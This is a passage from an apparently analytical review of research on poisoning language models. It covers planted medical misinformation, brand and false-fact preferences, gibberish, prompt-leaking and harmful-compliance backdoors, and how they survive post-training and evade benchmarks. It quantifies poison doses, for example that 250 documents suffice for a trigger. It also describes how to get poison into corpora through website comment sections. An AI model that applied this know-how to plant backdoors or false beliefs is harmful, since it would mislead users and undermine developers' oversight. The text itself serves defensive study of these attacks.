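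These experiments show that exam scores overstate how well models answer without options. But none of them involved poisoned models, so they don't show that poison harms written answers more than multiple-choice answers. Alber's results don't settle this either, because the two kinds of test differed in subject as well as format. The written passages were about the attacked concepts (and, in the first experiment, the control concepts too), while the exams covered all of medicine. An experimenter could separate the effects of subject and format by giving a clean and a poisoned model exam questions about vaccines, once with options and once without.

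Memorisation is a less convincing explanation. These exams are public, and a model that had memorised the answers could keep its score whatever else it learned. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the best models could reconstruct about a quarter of the questions from the options alone. But every model answered most questions correctly without being able to reconstruct them (56% to 71% of the total, depending on the model).

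### GPT-4o's scores after poisoned fine-tuning

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on responses to 1,000 hospital patient notes. The poisoned responses argued against the covid-19 vaccine, prescribed a dangerous combination of drugs, or ordered unnecessary scans. For each task they trained one model on clean responses and one entirely on poisoned ones, so the share of poisoned data was far larger than in any of Alber's experiments. They describe the models' benchmark scores as "of the same level".

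The scores, in percent, were as follows, with the clean model first:

| Task | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine advice | 81.93 → 78.87 | 73.58 → 69.88 | 64.30 → 62.30 |
| Prescribing | 80.83 → 80.20 | 73.06 → 71.72 | 67.70 → 61.20 |
| Ordering tests | 80.20 → 81.46 | 72.36 → 72.70 | 61.60 → 64.30 |

The benchmarks did register two statistically significant drops. The vaccine model lost 3.7 points on MedMCQA. Yang and colleagues give standard errors of 0.68 and 0.72 for the two scores, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.99 and the drop is about 3.7 standard errors. The prescribing model's loss of 6.5 points on PubMedQA is about 3.1 standard errors. With nine comparisons in the table, we would expect an occasional large difference by chance, but both drops remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

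It is less certain that the poison caused both drops. The three clean models differ from each other by 6.1 points on PubMedQA, almost as much as the prescribing model lost, so that drop may come largely from an unusually good clean model. On MedMCQA the clean models are within 1.3 points of each other, so the vaccine model's score stands out. But these standard errors don't include variation between training runs. If that variation were twice the sampling error, as in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the drop on MedMCQA would shrink to about 1.7 standard errors. The factor of two comes from a different kind of fine-tuning and may not apply to GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues would have to repeat the training several times to find out.

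Even taken at face value, the full drop on MedMCQA is much smaller than the change in the model's advice. GPT-4o recommended the vaccine for 99.5% of test patients after clean fine-tuning and 20.4% after poisoned fine-tuning. That 79-point change is about 21 times as large as the MedMCQA drop. The model that ordered unnecessary tests recommended an MRI for 97% of patients, compared with 45.5% for its clean counterpart, yet it scored slightly higher on all the benchmarks.

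A hospital that had only the vaccine model would see a score of 69.88% on MedMCQA. Without the clean model's score, it would have no reason to think this was low, and the score would not show that the model's vaccine advice needed checking.

### False facts inserted without training data

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) directly edited about 1.1% of a model's weights (its parameters) to replace a true association with a false one, for example so that insulin became a treatment for low blood sugar instead of high. They tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical statements and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and reported that performance on other tasks didn't decline.

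The claim that the edit left the model's performance unchanged rests on perplexity and on a set of prompts about matters the edit shouldn't have affected. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, and one false statement about insulin would hardly change that average. Neither measure is a medical exam, so the result doesn't show that medical exams miss planted falsehoods, though people sometimes cite it alongside the poisoning studies as evidence that they do.

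In another experiment, Han and colleagues wrote 1,048 false statements to match questions from the US medical licensing exam and inserted them into Llama-3 8B. The edited model gave a different answer from the original 36.0% of the time. This figure includes any answers that changed from wrong to right, so it isn't a drop in accuracy. Still, it suggests that exam questions can reveal false facts when the questions cover those facts. The lack of relevant questions is probably a larger problem for standard benchmarks than the exam format.

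### A test that would catch the damage

To find a planted claim reliably, a tester needs questions about that claim, answers in the model's own words, and a comparison model trained in the same way without the poisoned data. Ideally, the tester would have two comparison models, as in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments.

Alber's vaccine test had prompts on the right subject, free text and a clean model for comparison, but the researchers knew what they had planted. A defender who also knew the subject would need a little over 300 passages from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in harmful passages from 2.5% to 7.3%, the size inferred earlier for that test. If the attacker could have chosen any of 1,000 medical subjects, the defender would need more than 600,000 passages across both models, and about 25 of the subjects would look significantly worse by chance. A threshold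 strict enough to prevent such false alarms would require about three times as many passages.

No group of doctors could read that much, so a model would have to do most of the grading. Nananukul and Kejriwal had an independent expert check 50 of their grader's verdicts, and the expert agreed with 49. But their grader could compare each answer with the official one, and a defender searching for unknown falsehoods has no official answers for most subjects. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell clean responses from malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Random guessing would do far better, so the figure presumably counts only the malicious responses, nearly all of which GPT-4 accepted as clean. Alber and colleagues instead checked medical statements against a knowledge graph, a database of known relationships between drugs, diseases and symptoms.

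The clean twin is even harder to get. Training one requires a corpus without the false documents, but a defender who could identify those documents would delete them. Training the twin also costs as much as training the original model. Another company's model would be a cheaper comparison, but if that company collected the same web pages, its model may have learned the same false claim.

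## Do beliefs planted in pretraining survive chatbot training?

Alber and colleagues never turned their medical models into chatbots, and that training might have removed the errors before any patient saw them. Zhang and colleagues tested this possibility with other false claims by pretraining clean and poisoned models and giving them all the same chatbot training. The poisoned models still favoured the planted answers more often than the clean ones did. A later experiment with mostly smaller models found a clear effect before chatbot training, but most of it disappeared afterwards in the larger of these models.

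### Five models turned into chatbots

Zhang and colleagues used the training code of OLMo, an open family of language models, to train models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, which is about 166 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 14 for the largest, less than the Chinchilla-optimal 20. The largest model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks. The original OLMo model of that size, which trained on about 20 times as much text, averaged 63%.

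Post-training had two stages, SFT and then DPO. For SFT, the researchers used OpenAssistant, a collection of example conversations, to make the models helpful. To make the models safe, they added the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, which contains pairs of answers in which people marked the better one. Some of those answers were unsafe, so they filtered them out with an automatic classifier. They then applied DPO with the same two datasets.

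In this study, an attack "persists" if it has a measurable effect after both stages, compared with a clean model that went through the same training. An attack can meet this definition even if less than half of its original effect survives.

Chat models use fixed strings of text to mark who is speaking, and each model family has its own format. The attacker in this study doesn't know which format the developer will use. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote the poison in the formats of five existing models, including Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used a different format for their own chatbots, so a planted behaviour could survive only if it carried over to a format that wasn't in the poison.

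### A hundred planted preferences

To test belief manipulation, the researchers chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs of things that can be compared factually. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with two opposite answers. Forty of the questions went into the poisoned data with the answer the attacker wanted, and the other ten were kept for testing. The researchers chose the favoured product in each pair at random, such as Citroen over Renault and Netflix over Amazon Prime Video. The planted factual claims included that Europe is larger than Africa and that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar.

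The test didn't require the chatbot to write anything. For a held-out question $x$, the researchers calculated the probability that the model gave to each of the two prepared answers, and counted the attack as successful if

$$P(y_{\text{planted}} \mid x) > P(y_{\text{opposite}} \mid x).$$

On a question about printers, a model counts as preferring the planted answer if it gives "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" a higher probability than the same sentence with the names swapped. The researchers also tested the clean model, because it will sometimes prefer the planted answer too. They chose the favoured product at random, so on product questions the clean model should prefer the planted answer about half the time.

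All 100 pairs probably shared one training run at each model size. Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 models, covering seven poisoning settings at five sizes, each saved after each of three training stages. The four attacks at the main dose and the three lower doses of the gibberish attack account for all seven settings, so the 105 models include no separate runs for products and facts, and no repeats.

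The poisoning rate was 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, which is about 1 million per pair if every pair got an equal share. A short question and answer with its format markers takes around 50 tokens, so the model was trained on roughly 20,000 false chats about each pair. There were only 40 different questions per pair, so each exchange must have appeared about 500 times across the five formats. Using a million tokens on whether Mont Blanc is taller than Everest is a much more concentrated attack than that of Alber and colleagues, who used a million tokens of misinformation for the whole subject of vaccines.

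### How large were the shifts?

Zhang and colleagues show how much more often the poisoned model preferred the planted answer than the clean model did, but only in bar charts without exact values. The highest mark on the scale is 25 percentage points, so the largest increase can't have been much more than that. They describe the bias as consistent for both products and facts.

Each score covers 500 questions, ten for each of 50 pairs. An increase of 10 points would mean that 50 more answers matched what the attacker wanted. Those could be one answer from every pair or all ten from five pairs, so the average can't distinguish a slight change on every subject from a complete change on a few and none on the rest.

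The number of pairs also limits the precision. A score near 50% would have a standard error of about 2 points if the 500 questions were independent, but questions about the same pair probably tend to come out the same way. If they always did, the standard error would be 7 points, the same as for 50 independent questions. The effect went in the same direction at five separately trained model sizes, so chance is unlikely to have produced the whole result, though small differences between the sizes mean little.

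An increase of at most about 25 points is fairly modest for this dose. Very little ordinary text can directly compare Mont Blanc with Everest, so 20,000 chats should easily outweigh it. Post-training may have removed much of the effect, or the models may have learned the 40 repeated exchanges well but applied them less reliably to new questions. The study has no matching scores from before post-training, which would be needed to tell these explanations apart. The researchers found it hard to measure a chat behaviour in a model that couldn't yet chat, so they give only examples from that stage. In one, the 7-billion-parameter model recommends HP over Epson for high-volume printing, in fluent and convincing prose.

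The paper also gives an example from after post-training. When asked whether Texas has a greater area than California, the chatbot answered that Texas is slightly smaller, and gave their areas as 121,500 and 126,500 square miles. (The true figures are about 269,000 and 164,000.) So at least one planted falsehood still appeared in a chatbot's answer after post-training, with made-up numbers to support it.

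Neither one example nor the probability test shows how often this happened. Suppose a chatbot would almost always begin its answer with "Everest, at 8,849 metres". If the prepared false sentence has a probability of two in a billion and the prepared true one has one in a billion, the attack counts as a success, although nearly every user would get the right answer. The test can also miss real damage, because a false answer can become much more probable without overtaking the true one. A shift of 25 points in this test could therefore correspond to a larger or smaller shift in what users read.

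### The 0.001% result is for gibberish

The other three attacks in the study were backdoors, also at a rate of 0.1%. The first was the gibberish backdoor, which Zhang and colleagues call denial-of-service. They counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity under Llama 3 was above 100, which roughly means the average token had a probability below 1%. After SFT and DPO, the poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. Without the trigger, their answers were indistinguishable from the clean models' by the same measure.

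The second backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose a company's private instructions. The researchers measured how much of the prompt leaked in the worst of ten attempts. Above 1 billion parameters, the poisoned models leaked more than clean models attacked with a handwritten extraction prompt. In the smallest model, the handwritten prompt worked better than the backdoor.

The third attack was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and it did not measurably persist. The trigger often made the answers incoherent, but the classifier found no consistent increase in unsafe ones. In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues concluded that ordinary safety training had overwritten the backdoor. This seemed to contradict the sleeper agents experiments, where backdoors survived such training. They withdrew that explanation in the 2025 ICLR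 version, which reports that the models couldn't reliably produce the behaviour even before any safety training. The failed attack is therefore poor evidence that post-training removes planted behaviour.

Because pretraining is expensive, the researchers tested smaller shares of poisoned data (0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%) only for their most effective attack, the gibberish one. The backdoor worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still clearly survived post-training at 0.001%.

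The best-known result from Zhang and colleagues, that poisoning persists at a rate of 0.001%, doesn't apply to false beliefs. The abstract attributes it to "simple attacks like denial-of-service", which a reader could easily take to include planted facts, but the study tested belief manipulation only at 0.1%, a rate 100 times higher. Alber's study adds to the confusion because vaccine misinformation at 0.001% did increase harmful answers there. Those models had no chatbot training, however, so neither study shows that false facts survive it at that rate.

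If 100 pairs shared 0.1% of the tokens, each pair received only 0.001%. An attacker who cared about only one comparison might therefore need to poison only 0.001% of the tokens, but this assumes that training on some pairs didn't strengthen the effect of others. It may have, because all the chats had the same structure and all 50 factual pairs taught the model to give the wrong answer to a comparison. Testing this would require a model poisoned on only one pair.

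### Planting product claims in comment sections

The experiments for *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* did use one pair per model, and at three doses. The researchers, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, also investigated how the text could get into a corpus in the first place. (Zhang and colleagues had inserted theirs directly, and argued that an attacker could reach 0.1% through Wikipedia.)

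The planted claims would enter training data through the comment sections of ordinary websites, where automated accounts already post propaganda for people to read. To simulate this without posting on real sites, the researchers took saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in open training corpora, and replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the software that had produced Dolma 3, a more recent version of Dolma.

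The researchers found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages. When the software extracted the main text from a page, it kept the planted comment 71.9% of the time. Rules about such things as length and repetition then rejected most of the pages, leaving 28.8%. Of those, 40.4% passed the checks for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality classifier. Together the filters kept about 5.5%, so the chance that a comment aimed at a random page would end up in the corpus was

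$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%.$$

Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because the rest of each page was different. This is an advantage over publishing the same short chat on hundreds of separate pages, where a developer could delete the copies. The quality classifier didn't reliably remove false claims either, and passed a comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia.

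The estimate is probably too high for a real attacker. It counts every page that has comments, but in the researchers' survey, only about 23% of such pages had a form that accepts comments without an account. If the attacker didn't register accounts, their chance would fall to about 0.03%. The researchers also acknowledge that some sites have bot defences that aren't visible in a saved page. They tested only one company's filters, so another developer's might keep more or less of the text.

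The 0.13% is a share of pages, not a poisoning rate, and a comment is only a small part of a page. If the filters treat pages with and without comments alike, an attacker who commented on every page with a comment section would reach about 2.4% of the documents in the finished corpus (3.4% times 71.9%). If the average document has 1,000 tokens and each comment has 50, the poison would make up about 0.12% of all tokens. On these assumptions, a poisoning rate of 0.1% would require commenting on most of the pages with comment sections. A rate of 0.001% would require commenting on about one in a hundred of them, which is more realistic.

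Some developers now have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them, and the researchers tested how this affects each of Zhang's four attacks. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, repeated prompts in 1.0%, and the trigger in harmful-request chats in 6.7%. But a claim that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%, because it was ordinary prose and they had asked the model to preserve the meaning. Rephrasing therefore removes the gibberish backdoor, which needed the smallest dose in Zhang's experiments, more often than it removes the brand claim.

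### What remained after fine-tuning

The researchers then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, at 40 tokens per parameter. They used three of Zhang's product pairs: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. Each poisoned model was trained on claims about only one pair. As in Zhang's study, the researchers put 40 exchanges per pair into the training data and tested the model on new ones (20 this time) by comparing the probabilities of two answers with the names swapped. They post-trained the models with SFT on general chat and safety examples, without DPO.

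The table gives the shift in preference towards the favoured brand, in percentage points compared with a clean model of the same size. Each cell shows the shift before SFT, then after it. The last column gives the share of the shift that remained after SFT at the highest dose.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | Kept at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 | 40% |
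| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 | 14% |

The poison clearly worked before SFT, even at 0.001%. At 0.1%, it raised the favoured brand's score by about 20 points at every model size, from just over 50% to between 71% and 74%. This seems close to the ceiling for this method. At 0.1%, the largest model trained on about 52 million tokens of poison, all of it about one pair of brands and made from the same 40 exchanges. If an exchange takes 50 tokens, the model saw each one about 26,000 times. Oddly, so much repetition didn't push the score closer to 100%. Perhaps the models memorised the exchanges and learned only a weak general preference for the brand.

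After SFT, the two largest models kept shifts of only 0.9 to 3.3 points, and it isn't clear that these differ from zero. The 709-million-parameter model shifted less with 0.1% poison than with 0.001%, so the numbers must include at least a point or so of noise. All six shifts are positive, but they aren't independent, because the three for each size share one clean baseline. An unusually low baseline would raise all three. This may have happened at 1.3 billion parameters, where the clean model scored 51.3% after SFT and the poisoned ones scored between 53.6% and 54.6%, since the clean 709-million-parameter model scored 53.5%.

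In most cases, a larger share of the shift remained after chatbot training at the smaller doses. At 0.001%, 60% to 66% of the shift remained in the three smallest models, and 14% and 21% in the two largest. These shares are less reliable than those at 0.1% because they come from dividing one small number by another.

The format of the poison made little difference before SFT. The researchers tried chats labelled "User" and "Assistant", chats labelled "Q" and "A", and plain text with no labels. The unlabelled text would be the hardest for a developer to recognise, because comments on real websites normally look like that. All three formats produced shifts of 17 to 21 points at the highest dose. After SFT, the unlabelled version had the largest effect of the three in the smallest model (9.0 points). In the largest model it had none (−0.3), and SFT neutralised it more completely than the other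 two.

### Removed or only hidden?

Scores may have fallen after SFT because the training weakened the planted preference or because the test format changed. The researchers tested each pretrained model in the format of its poison, for instance with "User" and "Assistant" labels, but tested the fine-tuned models in the format of the new chatbot. If a model had learned to favour Citroen only in text that looks like the poison, its score would fall in the new format even if SFT had left everything it learned intact.

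Larger models could appear to forget more because they are better at keeping formats apart. Testing the fine-tuned models again in the poison's original format would help to settle this. If the preference returned, that would mean SFT had hidden it rather than erased it. The difference may not matter much to someone using the chatbot normally, but it matters to a developer, because further training or an unusual prompt could bring a hidden preference back.

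Variety of format might also explain why Zhang and colleagues found a consistent effect in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They wrote their poisoned text in five formats, while each model in the propaganda experiments was trained on only one. The variety may have trained the models to give the same answer regardless of format.

The amount of poison probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Each of Zhang's pairs received about 0.001% of the training tokens, the same as the lowest dose in the propaganda experiments, where the shift in the largest model fell from 11.2 to 2.3 points. The higher doses in the propaganda experiments should, if anything, have made that attack more persistent than Zhang's. The two teams also fine-tuned on different conversations, and one set may have changed the models more than the other. Another possibility is that the 100 pairs in Zhang's experiment reinforced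 one another. Without exact values for Zhang's shifts, it's hard to say how large the disagreement is, let alone which explanation is right.

A planted false claim can survive post-training because few of the example conversations in SFT were probably about its subject, such as the height of Mont Blanc or the reliability of French cars. If no example contradicts the claim, SFT doesn't directly train the model against it, and any effect on the claim is a side effect of teaching the model to chat.

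### Does size protect a model?

Zhang and colleagues saw no differences that model size clearly explained, either for belief manipulation or for most of their other attacks. The larger models in the table kept less of the planted preference, which makes them seem safer, but larger models were more vulnerable to prompt repetition.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of model size. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, so their larger models had less training relative to their size, which they suggest may explain the lack of a pattern. In the propaganda experiments, the amount of training grew in proportion to model size, but the amount of poison grew too. At 0.001%, the smallest model was trained on about 26,000 poisoned tokens and the largest on about 520,000. This could be why the shift before SFT rises with size in the 0.001% column, although it would also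 rise if larger models were better at learning from rare text.

In the propaganda experiments, size does look protective after SFT, because the larger models kept less of the propaganda even though they had seen more poison. But the drop wasn't steady. At 0.1% poison, most of it came between 260 million and 709 million parameters, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept slightly more than the next smaller model. If the protection continued to grow with size, Zhang's 7-billion-parameter chatbot should have shown almost no effect, but it did show one. I would not rely on size to protect a commercial model, which may be a hundred times larger than any of these and has had far more training of every kind.

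### Longer post-training and written answers

The post-training in both studies was short by current standards. Zhang and colleagues used SFT and DPO on two public datasets, and the propaganda researchers used only SFT, going through their examples twice. Companies now train their chatbots on much more material and often add a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that backdoors persisted through the longer training that turns a model into an agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, but nobody has shown the same for a false fact.

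Chatbot training could remove planted beliefs or leave them in place. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers would penalize a model for claiming that Europe is larger than Africa, if the training included that question. More training on unrelated subjects, such as programming, might not affect the claim. In the propaganda experiments, SFT removed most of a brand preference from the larger models as a side effect. Longer training might remove the rest, but that is a guess based on models with at most 1.3 billion parameters.

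There is also less evidence for planted falsehoods than for planted preferences. Only Zhang's 50 factual pairs had a wrong answer. All three pairs in the propaganda experiments were brands, and a model with no strong reason to prefer Renault should be easier to sway than one that has read the heights of the two mountains being compared many times. The result that a dose of 0.001% survives SFT in small models applies to preferences between products and has not been repeated with facts.

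Finally, both teams scored prepared answers instead of reading what the chatbots wrote. A chatbot can give a long answer that mentions both sides, declines to choose, or corrects itself halfway through, and a comparison between two sentences misses all of this. Alber and colleagues had people judge free text. Doing so before and after each stage of post-training, over several training runs, would show how much planted misinformation reaches a chatbot's users.

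## Does the attacker need a share of the data or a fixed number of documents?

Larger models usually train on larger corpora, so an attacker's documents are mixed with more clean text. The fixed-share hypothesis is that the poison must stay at the same percentage of the corpus, so an attacker needs 20 times as many documents when the corpus is 20 times as large. The fixed-count hypothesis is that the same number of documents is enough however large the corpus becomes.

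Alber and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data when they estimated what it would take to attack a larger model. Their vaccine test used 2,000 false articles in about 100 billion tokens. LLaMA 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as many, so they multiplied the number of articles by 20. In the Ars Technica article that Kowatek reposted, they write that attacking the 70-billion-parameter version "would require 40,000 articles costing under US$100.00 to generate". If a fixed number were enough, the attacker would need only 2,000 articles, which would cost $5. The difference in writing costs is trivial, but getting 40,000 pages into a developer's corpus is much harder than getting 2,000 in.

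Nine months later, Souly and colleagues tested both hypotheses on backdoors. The researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

### Seventy-two models with a gibberish backdoor

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on a Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the optimal amount, for eight combinations of model and corpus size. For each combination they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they trained every setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

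The backdoor was the gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text from The Pile, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training data.

To test a model, the researchers had it continue the beginnings of 300 texts it hadn't trained on, both with and without the trigger. They then compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is high for text that is hard to predict, such as gibberish. A perplexity of 10 means the text is as hard to predict as if each token were chosen from 10 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text had visibly degraded.

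With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, and 500 documents also worked everywhere. The attack failed with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. (That is longer than the recipe suggests, presumably because the random tokens came from a different tokenizer's vocabulary and the models' own tokenizer split them into more pieces.) As a share of the training data, this is

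$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\text{ billion}} = 0.0035\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260\text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

for the smallest and the largest model.

These results show that this backdoor does not require a fixed share of the training data. The smallest model needed more than 100 documents. The largest trained on nearly 22 times as much text, so it would have needed more than 2,100 documents at the same share, but 250 were enough.

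It's less certain that the number is constant. The same attacks would have succeeded and failed if the number of poisoned documents needed had risen from just over 100 in the smallest model to just under 250 in the largest. If the number grows as a power of the corpus size, the exponent can be at most $\log 2.5/\log 21.7 \approx 0.3$, so doubling the corpus would require up to 23% more poisoned documents. The real growth seems to have been smaller, because in the runs with 500 poisoned documents, models of all sizes acquired the backdoor after seeing similar numbers of them, within the variation between seeds.

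Model size and corpus size mostly increased together in this experiment, so larger models could have learned more from each poisoned document and offset any dilution by clean text. The extra runs at 600 million and 2 billion parameters help separate these effects because they vary the amount of text fourfold at each model size. The attack worked about equally well across that range. But a weak dilution effect would be easier to miss over a fourfold range than over a 22-fold one, and Souly and colleagues accept that larger models may be easier to poison.

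The model still learned the backdoor in the largest corpus, where the documents appeared about once every billion tokens, compared with once every 48 million in the smallest Chinchilla-optimal corpus. In a corpus the size of LLaMA 2's, they would appear once every 8 billion tokens, which is sparser than anything the experiment tested.

### Switching from English to German

Breaking a model's output may be easier than teaching it something specific, so the researchers also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They inserted a trigger of three Latin-sounding words into ordinary texts and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. To save compute, they resumed training Pythia 6.9B with these texts mixed in instead of pretraining new models.

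The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than the rate. In runs of 300 training steps with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often. The researchers also resumed training from checkpoints taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 batches. Four batches containing only poisoned examples gave a high success rate each time, although the last checkpoint had already seen four times as much clean text as the first.

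Four Pythia batches contain about 4,100 examples, many more than 250, probably in part because the poison was packed into so few batches. A model updates its parameters once per batch, so 500 poisoned examples affect only one update if they share a batch, but 500 updates if each is in a different batch. When Souly and colleagues put more poison into each batch, the models needed more examples in total, and they suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. An attacker's web pages would rarely end up in the same batch, so this wouldn't be much of an obstacle in practice. Still, 250 documents worked for one backdoor under one set of training conditions, and other behaviours may need more or fewer.

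Later clean training weakened the language backdoor. When the researchers continued training for at least 1,700 steps without poison, the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. The speed depended on how they had arranged the poisoned examples, but they tried only three arrangements and didn't find a clear pattern. This is one way corpus size could matter even for a backdoor. If the poisoned documents all appear early in training, a larger corpus means more clean training after them. Documents scattered at random keep appearing until near the end, so little clean training follows them.

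Standard benchmarks would not have revealed this backdoor either. One poisoned Pythia model scored within a percentage point of the clean model on each of eight tests.

### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

Varying the amount of clean data took much less compute in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to comply with harmful requests that included the trigger. For every poisoned example, they added one in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how often the backdoor worked.

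They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned ones to get a success rate above 80%. A formula that fits these results is

$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples and $\beta$ the number of poisoned ones. The number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate then grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$, which is extremely slow. For a success rate of 80%, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises it by about 17%. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so this one shouldn't be used to predict what happens with trillions of tokens.

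The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20 to 90. The order of the examples mattered too. When the Llama model was trained on all the poisoned examples first, training on 100,000 clean ones afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero.

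### No false facts among the behaviours tested

Gibberish, German and compliance with harmful requests are all backdoor behaviours. Souly and colleagues mention that researchers could measure belief manipulation during pretraining, but they didn't test it, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. Their results are evidence about how many documents it takes to attach a behaviour to a string that has no other use, so they don't show that 250 documents can change what a model says about vaccines.

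The researchers didn't turn their 72 models into chatbots, and they write that they haven't assessed whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a small simulation with the German backdoor, they fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training that teaches a model to give harmless answers to harmful requests. Fine-tuning on 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 examples reduced it to almost zero in Pythia.

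Zhang and colleagues, however, found that the gibberish backdoor survived ordinary post-training. One likely reason for the difference is that the simulation trained the model directly not to answer in German. Developers can do something similar for harmful requests, because they know the general problem in advance. To do this for a planted falsehood, they would need to know which claim the attacker had chosen.

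### When more true text dilutes a false claim

In a hypothetical case, an attacker adds a million tokens of false text about a drug to a corpus that contains 50 million tokens of true text about it. The false text makes up about 2% of the corpus's text on the drug. A developer later builds a corpus 20 times larger, with a billion tokens of true text about the drug, so the same million false tokens make up 0.1%. Under the fixed-share hypothesis, the attacker would now need 20 million false tokens, enough to bring the share back to 2%.

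More generally, if an attacker adds $F$ false tokens to a corpus of $N$ tokens, and a fraction $t$ of the corpus is true text about the same subject, the false share of the subject is

$$q = \frac{F}{F + tN}.$$

For a well-documented fact, the attacker must increase $F$ in proportion to $N$ to keep $q$ constant. An invented trigger has no competing text, so $t=0$ and $q=1$ at any corpus size, and the attacker needs only enough documents for the model to learn to connect the trigger with the intended behavior. So a fixed number of documents could be enough for backdoors, while false claims about familiar subjects require a fixed share of the data.

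This assumes that a model repeats a falsehood about as often as the falsehood appears in its corpus. Real models may respond less smoothly. In experiments with continued pretraining, *Layer of Truth* (2025) found that a model's answers flipped abruptly instead of changing in proportion to the false text.

The example also assumes that the amount of true text about the drug grows with the corpus. A developer who doubles a corpus by adding computer code adds almost nothing about the drug. If the drug is obscure, the smaller corpus may already contain most of the pages that mention it. In these cases $tN$ barely increases, and a fixed number of false documents would still work. A made-up subject, such as a drug that doesn't exist, has no true text to compete with and would behave like a trigger. The fixed-share hypothesis is therefore most plausible for subjects that people write about a lot,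 and an attacker who can choose the subject could avoid them.

### Clean data can make a backdoor stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report fine-tuning experiments in which a backdoor appeared only after they added clean examples. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists. The lists contained no German words, but earlier research had found that a model can pick up traits from a copy of itself even through data unrelated to those traits.

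A model trained on 5,000 of the poisoned lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for as long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so the extra training steps don't explain the result.

Their explanation is that the poisoned lists always combine the number task with the name, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. The ordinary lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name. In their simplified model, the fraction of the trait that appears after the trigger is

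$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + s\,n_c)},$$

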